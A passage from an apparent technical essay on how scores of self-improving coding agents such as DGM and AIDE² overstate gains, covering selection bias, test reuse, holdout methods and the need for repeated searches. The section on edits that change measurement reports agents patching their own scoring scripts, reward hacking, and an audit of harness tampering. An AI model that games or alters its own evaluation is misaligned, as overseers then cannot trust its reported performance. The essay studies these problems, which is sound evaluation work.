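The 140 tasks include none from Sphinx, and the different mix of projects could shift the score by itself. Comparing the best agent with the starting agent on the same 140 tasks would avoid this problem. Even then, the tasks would not be entirely fresh, because although they were not used in the screening, they contributed to the totals that identified the best of the eight.

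Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence in an experiment they ran to test whether the agent's improvements carried over to other language models. They took the first agent and the best agent, replaced the underlying model, and ran both on the 200 tasks again. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% for the first agent to 33.0% for the best one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. They had already chosen the best agent, so lucky attempts that influenced the choice could not affect the new scores. These runs show that the best agent's scaffold is better than the first agent's with at least two other models. We can't use them to correct the 50.0%, because the gain depends heavily on the model and the tasks were the same ones that had guided the search.

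### The drop on Polyglot

On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues tested the chosen agent on more tasks, using the same model as in the search. Its score fell from 38.0% on the 50-task subset to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent's score barely changed, from 14.0% to 14.2%. The apparent gain therefore shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5.

Selection bias predicts this pattern. The best agent's score should fall because that agent was chosen for its score on the 50-task subset. The starting agent was not chosen this way, so there is no reason to expect its score to fall. A drop of about 7 points is also plausible. If run-to-run variation accounts for the same share of the variance as it did for Qwen3-32B, the score of an agent with a true rate of 31% would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points on 50 tasks. The best of five such agents would then score about 6 points above its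 true rate on average, and the best of 20 about 9 points above.

The drop is still weak evidence that picking the best score exaggerated the gain. A score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.9 points, so a drop of 7.3 points could easily have occurred without selection. The close match between the starting agent's two scores is partly luck, since 14% on 50 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The search also used test results from the 50 tasks to decide what to edit, which can itself produce a drop. Whatever caused the drop, 16.5 points is the better estimate of the Polyglot gain.

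### Searches that measured the bias directly

Hu and Tang ran searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the instruction that it used to solve a task. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and grade-school math (GSM8K). In each generation, the model was given the current instruction and four failures, and wrote four new versions. The program tested them on the same small selection set every time and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. To measure true progress, Hu and Tang scored the results on 600 held-out items, which had no influence on the search.

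The main study included eight searches for each of four combinations of model and task, and its hypotheses were fixed in writing before it began. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Banking77 came close to a real-life null curve, in which the reported score rises without any real improvement. With 16 items, its reported score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy changed by −0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7.

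The same study supports the theory behind the null curve. For instructions accepted in the first generation, before any reuse of the selection set, a version of the expected-maximum model predicted average overstatements of 9.0 points with 16 items and 3.8 with 64. The observed averages were 9.1 and 3.2. The predictions were much less accurate for individual combinations of model and task, and some were off by several points. The formula can therefore estimate the typical size of the bias, but it can't exactly correct the result of one search.

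Most edits in these searches did harm. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one, depending on the setting. The null curve assumes edits are neutral. Harmful edits leave fewer candidates that could get the best score by luck, but the reported score can still rise while the agent stays the same or gets worse.

The same bias appears in GEPA, a published optimizer that evolves prompts and returns the candidate with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation items, the gain on TREC was 38.8 points by validation score but 19.2 on held-out data. On Banking77, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the validation score rose by 6.2 points, although the chosen prompt was 0.9 points worse than the original on held-out data. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets,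 so these figures don't undermine them. The exaggeration arises when someone treats the optimizer's internal score as the result.

The exaggeration is smaller when the evaluation set is larger and there are fewer candidates. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, a different group from DGM's) tested two prompt-search methods with eleven open-weight models on exam questions in math and law. When the top candidate was scored on the same questions used to pick it, its score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. Luck explains only part of that gap, because the reference value came from a rule that gives every candidate some weight instead of taking the single best. In several cases, the gap was still large enough to make a tuned prompt look better than the default when it was slightly worse.

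None of these experiments involved rewriting an agent's code. Hu and Tang's tasks have short answers and fixed scoring rules, and they expect the extra randomness of agents to make the bias larger, all else being equal. DGM scored its finalists on 200 tasks, which would make the bias smaller. The experiments show that the bias is real and shrinks as the selection set grows, but they can't be used to calculate how many points to subtract from a particular coding agent's score.

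### Remedies and what they cost

Whether to correct the bias depends on what the score is for. *Valuing Winners*, a 2026 paper on randomized experiments, notes that someone who only wants to pick the best option doesn't need an accurate estimate of its value. A developer who will use the top agent anyway can accept an inflated score, but a forecaster needs a corrected one to estimate how much the agent improved.

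The simplest remedy is to run the chosen agent again and report only the new score. Luck in the old attempts doesn't affect the new ones, so this removes the part of the bias that comes from run-to-run variation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that evaluating an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350 and a whole search about $22,000. At that rate, rescoring the winner on all 200 tasks would cost about $1,200, or 5% of the cost of the search, and rescoring the starting agent too would double that. The cost might be somewhat higher because DGM's better agents tend to use more computation. On Polyglot, 60 tasks cost about $5, so there is little reason not to rescore several times.

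Researchers must set the rule for which score to report before the new run. If they can report whichever of the two scores is higher, the new run only gives them another chance at a lucky result. Rescoring on the same tasks also doesn't remove any luck in the choice of tasks, which requires testing on new ones.

A developer can choose an agent using one set of tasks and report its score on another set, held back until the search is over. The held-back tasks give an unbiased estimate of the agent's score on other tasks from the same pool, but splitting leaves fewer tasks for both choosing and reporting. If DGM had divided its 200 tasks in half, the standard error of the reported score would have been 5.0 points instead of 3.5, and the choice among finalists would also have been less reliable. The added noise can outweigh the reduction in bias. In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' law experiments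 with the DSPy search method, a single split cut the average overstatement from 1.0 points to 0.4, but the typical error in either direction grew from 1.0 to 1.3. Averaging over many splits reduces the noise from any one split.

Adding new tasks is better than dividing a small set, and it doesn't have to take many. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the search had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search's nominal budget, and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error (root mean square) fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. They estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

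Holding back tasks makes reported gains more accurate, but it is less reliable as a way to find better instructions. Hu and Tang also tried splitting the selection set inside the loop, so that a new instruction had to win on one half and then beat the current instruction on the other. With 16 items, the final held-out gains were 1.6 points lower than under the ordinary rule (standard error 1.2).

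**Shrinkage.** This method needs no new runs. It pulls each score towards the average of a comparable group, by an amount that depends on how much of the spread is noise:

estimate = group mean + s²/(s² + e²) × (score − group mean)

Here s² is the variance of the true success rates and e² is the variance of the noise in each score. Subtracting e² from the variance of the observed scores gives an estimate of s². For example, suppose a group of candidates averages 35%, their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. Then s² is about 64 − 25 = 39, and the multiplier is 39/64, or 0.61. If the top candidate scored 50%, its estimated true success rate is about 44%.

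The correction can be large when there are few items. With 16 items, Hu and Tang found that the best candidate's real lead over its group was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the setting. In one check, the winners' average raw lead was 5.0 points above its held-out value, and shrinkage brought it to within 0.6 points. When they applied shrinkage to whole searches, it removed most of the average bias across 151 runs, but individual settings still had errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

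In an archive like DGM's, it is hard to choose which group's average to shrink the winner's score towards. Late candidates descend from better parents than early ones, so shrinking a late winner towards the whole archive's average would probably correct too much. Candidates with similar parents make a better group, though there may be few of them. The formula also assumes that true success rates roughly follow a normal distribution, so if one edit really was a breakthrough, shrinkage will remove part of the real gain.

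Researchers can measure this exaggeration directly with a no-change control, which runs the search using edits that can't help, such as changes to code comments. They keep the same tasks, stages and number of candidates, and plot the best score so far. Any rise comes from noise and selection, including effects of the staging that the simple calculation leaves out. At DGM's prices, scoring 41 unchanged copies on 60 SWE-bench tasks would cost about $14,000.

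A cheaper version of this control uses repeated runs of the starting agent. Ten runs on the 60 tasks would cost about $3,500 on SWE-bench or $50 on Polyglot. A program can then build an artificial candidate by picking one of the ten recorded results at random for each task, group 41 such candidates into an artificial search, and repeat this thousands of times. This gives a null curve, with a range around it, based on the agent's run-to-run variation. The curve describes luck only near the starting score, and noise is usually larger around 50%, so the control may understate the bias late in a successful search. It also can't reproduce what the real search gains from test feedback.

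Many more published curves could be compared with such a control. Hu and Tang cite one audit, by Xu and colleagues, that compares self-training gains with a measured null. A related test gives the unchanged agent the same number of attempts as the search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; "harness" is another word for scaffold) reports such a test, using three models and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. One system revised its scaffold over five rounds, while the original scaffold got five independent attempts at each task. A task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed the tests. The evolving scaffold averaged 79.0% and the unchanged one 82.0%. With so few tasks, the 3-point difference doesn't show that the revisions did harm. But without this comparison, 79.0% would have looked like a large improvement over the original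 scaffold's single-attempt score of 67.6%, when repeated attempts without any revision were enough to match it.

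## What repeated use of the same test tasks does to a score

Rerunning the winning agent on the same tasks removes the luck in its old attempts, but not the gains that are specific to those tasks. Suppose an agent would solve 40% of bug reports like the ones in DGM's benchmark, but edits made in response to failures on 60 particular tasks have raised its success rate on those 60 to 50%. Ten fresh runs on the same tasks would average about 50%. Because the extra 10 points persist across reruns, only a test on other tasks can distinguish them from general ability.

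Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. It can happen whenever information about the test tasks reaches the system being tested. In DGM, that information comes as text and scores.

### How DGM's test tasks reach its code

DGM's diagnosing model reads a failed task's private tests before writing the improvement request. The tests can therefore influence the agent's code indirectly, up to 80 times in an 80-round search.

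Scores carry information about the test tasks even if no model reads a test. If an edit happens to suit these tasks, the child scores higher, becomes a parent more often and spreads the edit through the archive. The reported 50.0% is then measured on the same pool of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score well by hard-coding solutions, but they say the prompt warns against repository-specific details such as file paths, and that their manual check found no memorized solutions. They add that the improvements often carry over to other tasks and models.

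Manual inspection is good for finding pasted solutions but can easily miss a sensible-looking edit that helps mainly on these tasks. For example, a hypothetical instruction to run the nearest existing test file before submitting a patch would be reasonable in any project. But it might help much more in Django, where most of DGM's tasks come from, than in a project with few tests. Nobody could tell from the code alone how many points depend on the choice of project.

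### How large the error can get

Suppose someone fixes k candidates before seeing any scores, and each candidate attempts n random tasks. With probability 1 − δ, every measured score will be within

√(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

of the candidate's true success rate. For 80 candidates, 60 tasks and δ = 5%, this is 26 points. The bound is loose, but it grows very slowly with the number of candidates. With 8,000 of them it would be 33 points.

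The guarantee fails once later candidates depend on earlier scores. Suppose a student who knows none of the answers to an exam of 60 yes/no questions hands in 80 random answer sheets and learns only the total score for each. He reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote among the 80 sheets. His calculated score on this exam is about 82%, but he would do no better than chance on a new one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use this kind of attack against competition leaderboards. With k answer sheets and n questions, the attack makes the error grow in proportion to √(k/n). A grader who adds suitable random noise to each total can slow the growth to roughly k^(1/4)/√n.

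Another way to look at this is to count how much the search learns. If all the feedback together could take at most 2^b different forms, the search can end in at most 2^b different agents, apart from randomness unrelated to the tasks. The first formula then applies with 2^b in place of k:

√((b × ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

A total score on 60 tasks has 61 possible values, which is just under 6 bits. A private test file can contain thousands of bits, many of them about what the correct answer must do. These figures are upper limits, and DGM isn't deliberately attacking its benchmark, but the theory provides no useful guarantee for a search that reads its own failures on so few tasks.

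### Restricting what the search learns

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose putting a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can use a separate training set freely. When the analyst asks how well a candidate does, the program compares its training and holdout scores. If they agree to within a threshold, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts the disagreement toward a fixed limit. The holdout size needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions and the square root of the number of times the analyst overfits.

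This would be hard to apply to 60 tasks. If DGM split them into 30 training tasks and 30 holdout tasks, the difference between the two scores of an agent with a 50% success rate would have a standard error of about 13 points from task sampling and run-to-run variation alone. The threshold would have to be at least that large, so the program would detect only severe overfitting.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism is simpler. It publishes a new best score only if a candidate beats the last published score by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the last published score. The table below shows an invented 80-round search on 60 tasks with a step of 5 points. It leaves out rounds in which the candidate scored below 23% or below a score already shown.

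| Round | Measured score | Needed for a new best | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | | 20% |
| 6 | 23.3% | Above 25% | 20% |
| 15 | 26.7% | Above 25% | 25% |
| 31 | 30.0% | Above 30% | 25% |
| 44 | 35.0% | Above 30% | 35% |
| 58 | 38.3% | Above 40% | 35% |
| 72 | 41.7% | Above 40% | 40% |

The search gets 80 answers, but only three of them contain a new score. There are about 46 million ways to place three increases among 80 rounds and 16 possible score levels, so the whole sequence carries roughly 25 bits of information. Publishing the exact total every round could reveal up to 474 bits.

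Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published best score is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), however participants use the feedback. This bound suits a competition with thousands of entries and a large test set, but for 80 candidates on 60 tasks the expression comes to about 50 points, even before multiplying by the theorem's constant. A 5-point step wouldn't stop selection bias here, because luck alone could lift the best of 41 unimproved candidates from 20% to about 29%, as calculated earlier, which is enough to trigger an increase. A larger step would prevent more false increases but also hide more real ones.

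The mechanism also depends on the published score being the only feedback, so rounding DGM's totals would help little while the diagnosing model still reads private tests from the same tasks.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

In practice, reusing a test set has often done much less damage than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for years to compare and tune models. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10.

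The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the longest tuning. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, shows competitors their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition and bases the final ranking on another part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

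Some of this optimism may carry over to DGM, because its search is short, at eighty rounds, and its edits are ordinary code that has to work on many tasks at once. But ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so chance errors in a score are about 29 times smaller than on 60 tasks, which leaves much less noise for a search to fit. Kaggle's competitors also received a total score on their hidden data, while DGM's diagnosing model receives a failed task together with its tests. The older results show that reuse is often harmless when the test set is large and feedback is limited, but DGM's search meets neither condition.

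### Scaffold searches scored on new tasks

Experiments on scaffold searches are more relevant, but their results conflict. Wang and colleagues, who found that an unchanged scaffold with five tries could match an evolved one, also split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final score. On those 34 tasks, the original and evolved scaffolds both averaged 63.2% across three models, and the individual models' scores changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points. The improvement seen when the same tasks were used for both searching and scoring disappeared, although a test with 34 tasks could have missed a real gain of a few points.

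*DarwinX* (2026) reports a search that evolved an agent called Monet on 94 training tasks from the TerminalWorld benchmark. Monet's score on a subset of those tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%. The frozen agent then solved 28 of 41 new tasks, or 68.3%, with a Wilson interval from 53% to 80%. A reader who saw only the training curve would therefore overestimate the agent. The 32-point difference isn't a clean estimate of overfitting, though, because the training subset was adaptive and served only for screening inside the search.

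*HarnessBank* (2026) provides the best evidence that gains can persist on unseen test tasks. Its procedure picks a winner on training tasks and scores it once on sealed test tasks. Six test gains were statistically significant, with p-values from below 0.0001 to 0.033. The clearest was 6.4 standard errors, on 168 AppWorld tasks. But on LiveCode, only 65% of a 21% training gain remained on the test tasks, although the paper warns that such ratios are noisy.

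So a scaffold search can produce real improvements while its scores overstate them. In Hu and Tang's prompt searches with 16 selection items, the overstatement was larger at the end than after the first generation, which suggests that it grows during a search. Their loop repeatedly chose winners on the same items and also showed the model its failures, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

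### DGM's transfer tests

Zhang and colleagues tested in several ways whether DGM's improvements carry over. The most useful tests run the best agent from one benchmark on the other, which had no influence on its search. The errors below are calculated as if the two agents' results were independent. The calculation assumes 200 SWE-bench tasks and 225 Polyglot tasks, the total of the splits in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*.

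| Evolved agent and test | First agent | Evolved agent | Gain in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 | 3.8 |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Polyglot agent on Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Polyglot agent on Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 | 4.5 |
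| SWE-bench agent on SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 4.4 |

The first result is clear evidence of a general improvement. The search that produced the SWE-bench agent did not use Polyglot, yet the agent solved twice as many Polyglot tasks as the starting agent, a gain of almost four standard errors.

The agent evolved on SWE-bench also did about as well as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The latter's full-benchmark score of 30.7% includes the 50 tasks that guided its search. If it solved 19 of those 50 again, as its 38.0% search score implies, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. If it solved fewer than 19 the second time, the figure for the other 175 would be a little higher. On exercises new to both agents, evolving on Polyglot seems to have brought no visible advantage over evolving on SWE-bench. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that DGM finds general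 improvements, but it also suggests that much of the difference between 38.0% and 30.7% was specific to the search tasks or due to luck.

The reverse transfer is inconclusive. A score of 24.5% is 49 of 200 tasks and doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 60, so it probably comes from the 200-task set. If so, the gain is nine tasks, or 1.1 standard errors. Pairing the results by task might reduce the standard error to about 3 points if these agents vary as much between runs as Qwen3-32B did, but the gain still wouldn't be statistically significant. Only the other transfer's gain is distinguishable from zero, though both are positive and Zhang and colleagues describe the gains across benchmarks as consistent.

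Changing the language model while keeping the benchmark tests whether the gains depend on the model. If an edit contained information about particular test tasks, another model could use it too, so the jump from 19.0% to 59.5% doesn't rule out adaptive overfitting. On Polyglot, the two Claude models each gain about three tasks, which is well within noise, while o3-mini, the model used in the search, gains 16.5 points. The scaffold probably compensates for weaknesses that o3-mini has and the Claude models don't. Zhang and colleagues cite the small Claude gains as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but the results don't support that claim.

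A search using only Polyglot's Python tasks produced an agent that clearly beat the starting agent on the other languages. This is encouraging, but Polyglot repeats some exercises across languages, so a task in another language can be a problem the search already used in Python.

### Keeping the reporting tasks separate

Several 2026 projects use separate tasks for search and evaluation. *HarnessCompass* (2026) searches on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and keeps the other 450 for the final evaluation. For an agent that solves half the tasks, the standard error is 2.4 points on the 450 and 7.1 on the 50. The paper also reports a combined score for all 500 tasks, which is less useful because it includes the search tasks. If the search had inflated the score on those 50 tasks by 20 points, the combined score would be 2 points too high.

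A random split tests whether an agent can handle new tasks from the same benchmark, but not whether it has become too specialized in that benchmark's projects and style of problem. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore adds five benchmarks that its first search stage never uses. During the search, each batch mixes tasks from five other benchmarks, so an edit has to work in several domains at once. The paper cites earlier studies in which gains shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks.

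Test data hidden from an agent isn't held out if the scores on it are used to choose between versions of that agent. This happens in AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, an AI research agent works on tasks such as training a model, guided by public scores, and submits one solution per task. The system scores these solutions on private data that the agent can't see and averages the results into a grade. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, rewrites the research agent's code, and keeps the new version only if its grade is the highest so far.

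This prevents the research agent from tuning its solutions directly to the private data. But the outer loop received a grade for each working candidate, and its reviewer could also explore the evaluation files. Over 99 proposed rewrites, the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. That curve has the same weaknesses as DGM's best-so-far curve, because the same grades were used to choose the winners and to measure them. Srikanth and colleagues say that the private grades can't establish generalization beyond the selection process.

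Srikanth and colleagues ran the starting agent, the best one at step 47 and the final one from step 85 on four outside benchmarks. Both later agents beat the starting one on all four, which is good evidence of real progress. The final agent beat the step-47 agent on two benchmarks and lost to it on the other two. They expect some reversals because the grade averages over very different tasks. Even so, the outside tests support the first half of the curve better than the second, which a test of only the final agent would not have shown.

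### Edits that change the measurement

Separate tasks don't help if the agent's edits can affect the scoring itself. AIDE² has a mild example. One task's private scoring script failed every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, and it seems to be one. But it means code under the search's control could influence the private grade, so part of the measured rise may come from the script working properly rather than from better research.

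They also checked for reward hacking, meaning here that code looks fast in an isolated test without a matching speedup in real use. On 38 test cases from a type of task outside the search, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, a drop of about nine cases, or roughly two standard errors. The human-designed comparison agent had a rate of 39%, only about three cases more than the final agent.

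In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the public records of DGM and four other systems for integrity problems, using a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to examine each round's code changes. The model flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of DGM's rounds. DGM's final best agents had inherited an average of 3.5 flagged problems from their ancestors, some dating from the first ten rounds.

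The audit's definition of tampering covers edits that lose records or attribute a result to the wrong version, as well as edits that inflate a score, so the 63.1% isn't an estimate of how often DGM cheated. In DGM, the largest group of findings, 30%, concerned how the agent records results. The auditing model also makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a round consisted of 15 harmless edits, each with a separate 6.3% chance of a false flag, the model would wrongly flag 62% of such rounds. The true number of edits per round may be much smaller, and the three authors checked a sample of the findings by hand. But without an error rate for complete, real code changes, the audit is more useful for finding possible tampering than for measuring how common it is. It also doesn't estimate how many points any flagged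 edit added to a score.

Ding and colleagues checked DGM's headline result more directly. They reran the official tests outside DGM's own system, after removing any changes an agent had made to test files, as DGM does before grading. The best agent's total didn't change, so falsified records can't explain the 50.0%. But the rerun used the same 200 tasks, so it can't detect edits to the agent that suit those tasks better than others.

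## How many complete searches a comparison needs

Testing an evolved agent on new tasks can show how good that agent is, but claims about self-improvement are usually about the method that produced it. For example, Zhang and colleagues claim that DGM beats versions of itself that lack one of its components, and a forecaster wants to know what the next DGM search would achieve. For both purposes, a complete search counts as one observation of the method, however many tasks are used to score its agents.

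### Why a search counts only once

Suppose a farmer fertilizes one field, leaves the next untreated, and measures 200 plants in each. He learns precisely how the two fields differ, but one may have better soil, and measuring more plants won't tell him how much of the difference comes from the fertilizer. Treating each plant as a separate test of the fertilizer is a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication.

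Self-improvement searches are especially prone to this problem because they build on their own early results. Zhang and colleagues describe one agent in their SWE-bench archive, node 24, as a key innovation that many later agents built on. If the edit that produced it had failed, or a few unlucky attempts had lowered its score, the search might have built on other agents instead. All of node 24's descendants share that luck, so they aren't independent evidence about the method.

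Suppose one edit adds 15 points, no other edit adds anything, and each round has a 2% chance of finding it. Over 80 rounds, about 80% of searches find the edit. The true success rates of the final agents have a standard deviation of 6 points across searches, and two searches using the same method end up 15 points apart about a third of the time. Scoring the final agents on thousands of tasks would measure that gap very precisely, but nobody could tell from the scores that it was due to luck.

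The variance of the average final score over S searches is

(σ_b² + σ_m²)/S

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the final agents' true success rates between searches, and σ_m is the error in measuring each one. More tasks or more attempts reduce only σ_m. With a single search there is no way to estimate σ_b at all. (If all the searches use the same tasks, the choice of tasks adds a further error that extra searches can't reduce.)

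Statistics from inside one search have the same weakness. About 41 of the full DGM's 80 children could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 for each of two reduced versions. If the children were independent trials, the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors. But a damaged tool in one ancestor can break many of its descendants, so 80 children provide less information than 80 independent trials would.

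Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that it is hard to predict how well a branch will do later. When they ran DGM on 60 SWE-bench tasks, an agent's own score correlated at only 0.29 with the best score among its descendants, or 0.41 if every agent counts equally. Noise in the scores probably partly explains the weak correlation, but two searches that look equally good at round 20 could still easily finish with different results.

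One search can be enough to show that a result is possible. DGM's SWE-bench search found an agent that also did much better on Polyglot, so searches of this kind can produce real improvements. It takes several searches to learn how often that happens, how large the typical gain is, or which component causes it.

### The precedent from reinforcement learning

In the 2010s, many papers on deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error to play games or control simulated robots, reported five training runs or fewer. The outcome of a run depends partly on its random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average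 learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They found that conclusions drawn from the usual handful of runs could change substantially if different runs were used. Two of the tools they recommended also apply to self-improvement.

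The first is the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games on a common scale, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose eight searches gain 2, 9, 10, 11, 12, 15, 16 and 37 points. One exceptional search pulls the ordinary mean up to 14, while the interquartile mean uses only the middle four and is 12. The interquartile mean describes a typical search better, but a developer who can run eight searches will keep the agent that gained 37, so for some forecasts the exceptional search matters most. With so few searches, a paper can list every score.

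The second tool, the stratified bootstrap, puts an interval around such an average. A program randomly draws from each game's runs, with replacement, as many runs as that game originally had. It then recalculates the average and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. This can work with few runs per game because the runs from 26 games can be combined in a huge number of ways.

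Self-improvement papers usually use only one or two benchmarks, and a single search produces the results on every task in a benchmark. A bootstrap therefore has to resample whole searches. Resampling individual task results would treat results from the same search as independent. Three searches allow only ten different resamples, which is too few for a useful confidence interval.

### Do both of DGM's components matter?

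Zhang and colleagues compare DGM with three reduced versions. In the first, the starting agent makes every edit, so the improved agents never get to do the improving. The second has no archive and always edits its latest working agent. A third version, DGM Greedy, always chooses the highest-scoring agent as the parent. These are the final results:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
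| Full DGM | 100 of 200 (50.0%) | 19 of 50 (38.0%) |
| DGM Greedy | 39.7% | 15 of 50 (30.0%) |
| Without self-improvement | 23 of 59 (39.0%) | 14 of 50 (28.0%) |
| Without the archive | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 7 of 50 (14.0%) |

The SWE-bench counts come from the archive that Ding and colleagues re-executed, and the Polyglot counts follow from the percentages. On SWE-bench, removing self-improvement lowers the score by 11 points. The standard error of that difference is about 7.3 points if the two results are independent, so the 95% interval runs from −3 to 25. Removing the archive lowers the score by 27 points, with a standard error of 6.5. On Polyglot, the same removals lower the score by 10 and 24 points, with standard errors of 9.4 and 8.4.

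These errors leave out selection bias and all variation between searches. If the true final scores had a standard deviation of 6 points between searches, as in the invented example, the SWE-bench gap would be 1.0 standard errors for self-improvement and 2.5 for the archive. So the archive result is fairly robust, but the self-improvement result is weak even before allowing for variation between searches.

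The archive comparison is less informative than it looks. The version without an archive scored no higher than the starting agent on Polyglot, and only two tasks higher on SWE-bench. Luck alone should have produced a larger gain, because the best score among 26 unimproved copies of a 20% agent would average about 28% on 60 tasks, by the same calculation as the null curve. Most of this version's candidates were therefore probably worse than the starting agent, or never attempted all 60 tasks. Without an archive, the system must build on its latest version and can't undo a harmful edit, so one bad edit early in one search might explain the whole result.

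DGM Greedy is a fairer comparison because it also keeps a record of earlier agents. The full system leads it by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, a difference no clearer than the self-improvement result. These comparisons support keeping some record of earlier agents, but they are much weaker evidence for branching from lower-scoring ones, as DGM does.

The SWE-bench comparisons also use different tasks. The full system's final agent attempted 200 tasks, while the others attempted about 60 from a different mix of projects. The best agent without self-improvement solved 23 of 59 tasks, one too few to pass the 40% threshold for the longer test.

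A better comparison would use only the tasks that both agents attempted, which anyone can do from DGM's public logs. The published totals are consistent with very different gaps between the agents. The full system's best agent was about 3 points ahead of the agent without self-improvement if it solved only 25 of the 60 screening tasks, the minimum for advancing, and 21 points ahead if it solved 36.

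Even this comparison would probably be inconclusive. If the full system's agent solved seven more of the shared tasks than the other agent, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if the other agent solved at most one task that the full system's agent failed. The Qwen3-32B figures imply that even two runs of the same agent would disagree on about 12 of 60 tasks, so the other agent would probably solve more than one.

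The versions also had unequal budgets. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each of the first two reduced versions cost about $10,000, less than half the cost of the full search. They could have run a reduced version twice for the cost of one full search and kept the better agent. With a standard deviation of 6 points between searches, the better of two would average 3.4 points above a single search, almost a third of the 11-point gap.

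### What three Polyglot searches add

Zhang and colleagues ran the cheaper search, DGM on Polyglot, three times. In an appendix, they report a mean score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and conclude that DGM gives consistent and reproducible results.

On 50 tasks, these figures fit searches that solved 19, 21 and 21. If the search in the main text is one of the three, its 38.0% is the lowest, so Zhang and colleagues didn't put their luckiest result in the headline. The usual 95% interval for a mean of three results uses the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation:

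40.7 ± 4.30 × 2.3/√3, or about 35% to 46%

A bootstrap of the same three scores would give a range of 38% to 42%, because the mean of a resample cannot fall outside the range of the observed scores. The standard deviation is also very uncertain, and its true value could be anywhere from 1.2 to 14.5 points by the normal-theory calculation.

Another reason to be careful about the 2.3 is that measurement noise and selection are enough to produce a spread of this size. Scores on 50 tasks probably vary by around 5 points from run to run, and the best of many scores varies only about half as much as a single score. All three scores may also be too high by similar amounts, and Zhang and colleagues report a full-benchmark result for only one of the final agents.

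The three DGM searches strengthen the comparison with the reduced versions. Their results give an estimated standard deviation of 2.3 points between searches. If each reduced version varies as much, the difference between DGM's three-search mean and a single search of a reduced version has a standard error of 2.3 × √(1 + 1/3), or 2.7 points.

| Reduced version on Polyglot | DGM's mean lead | Two-sided p-value |
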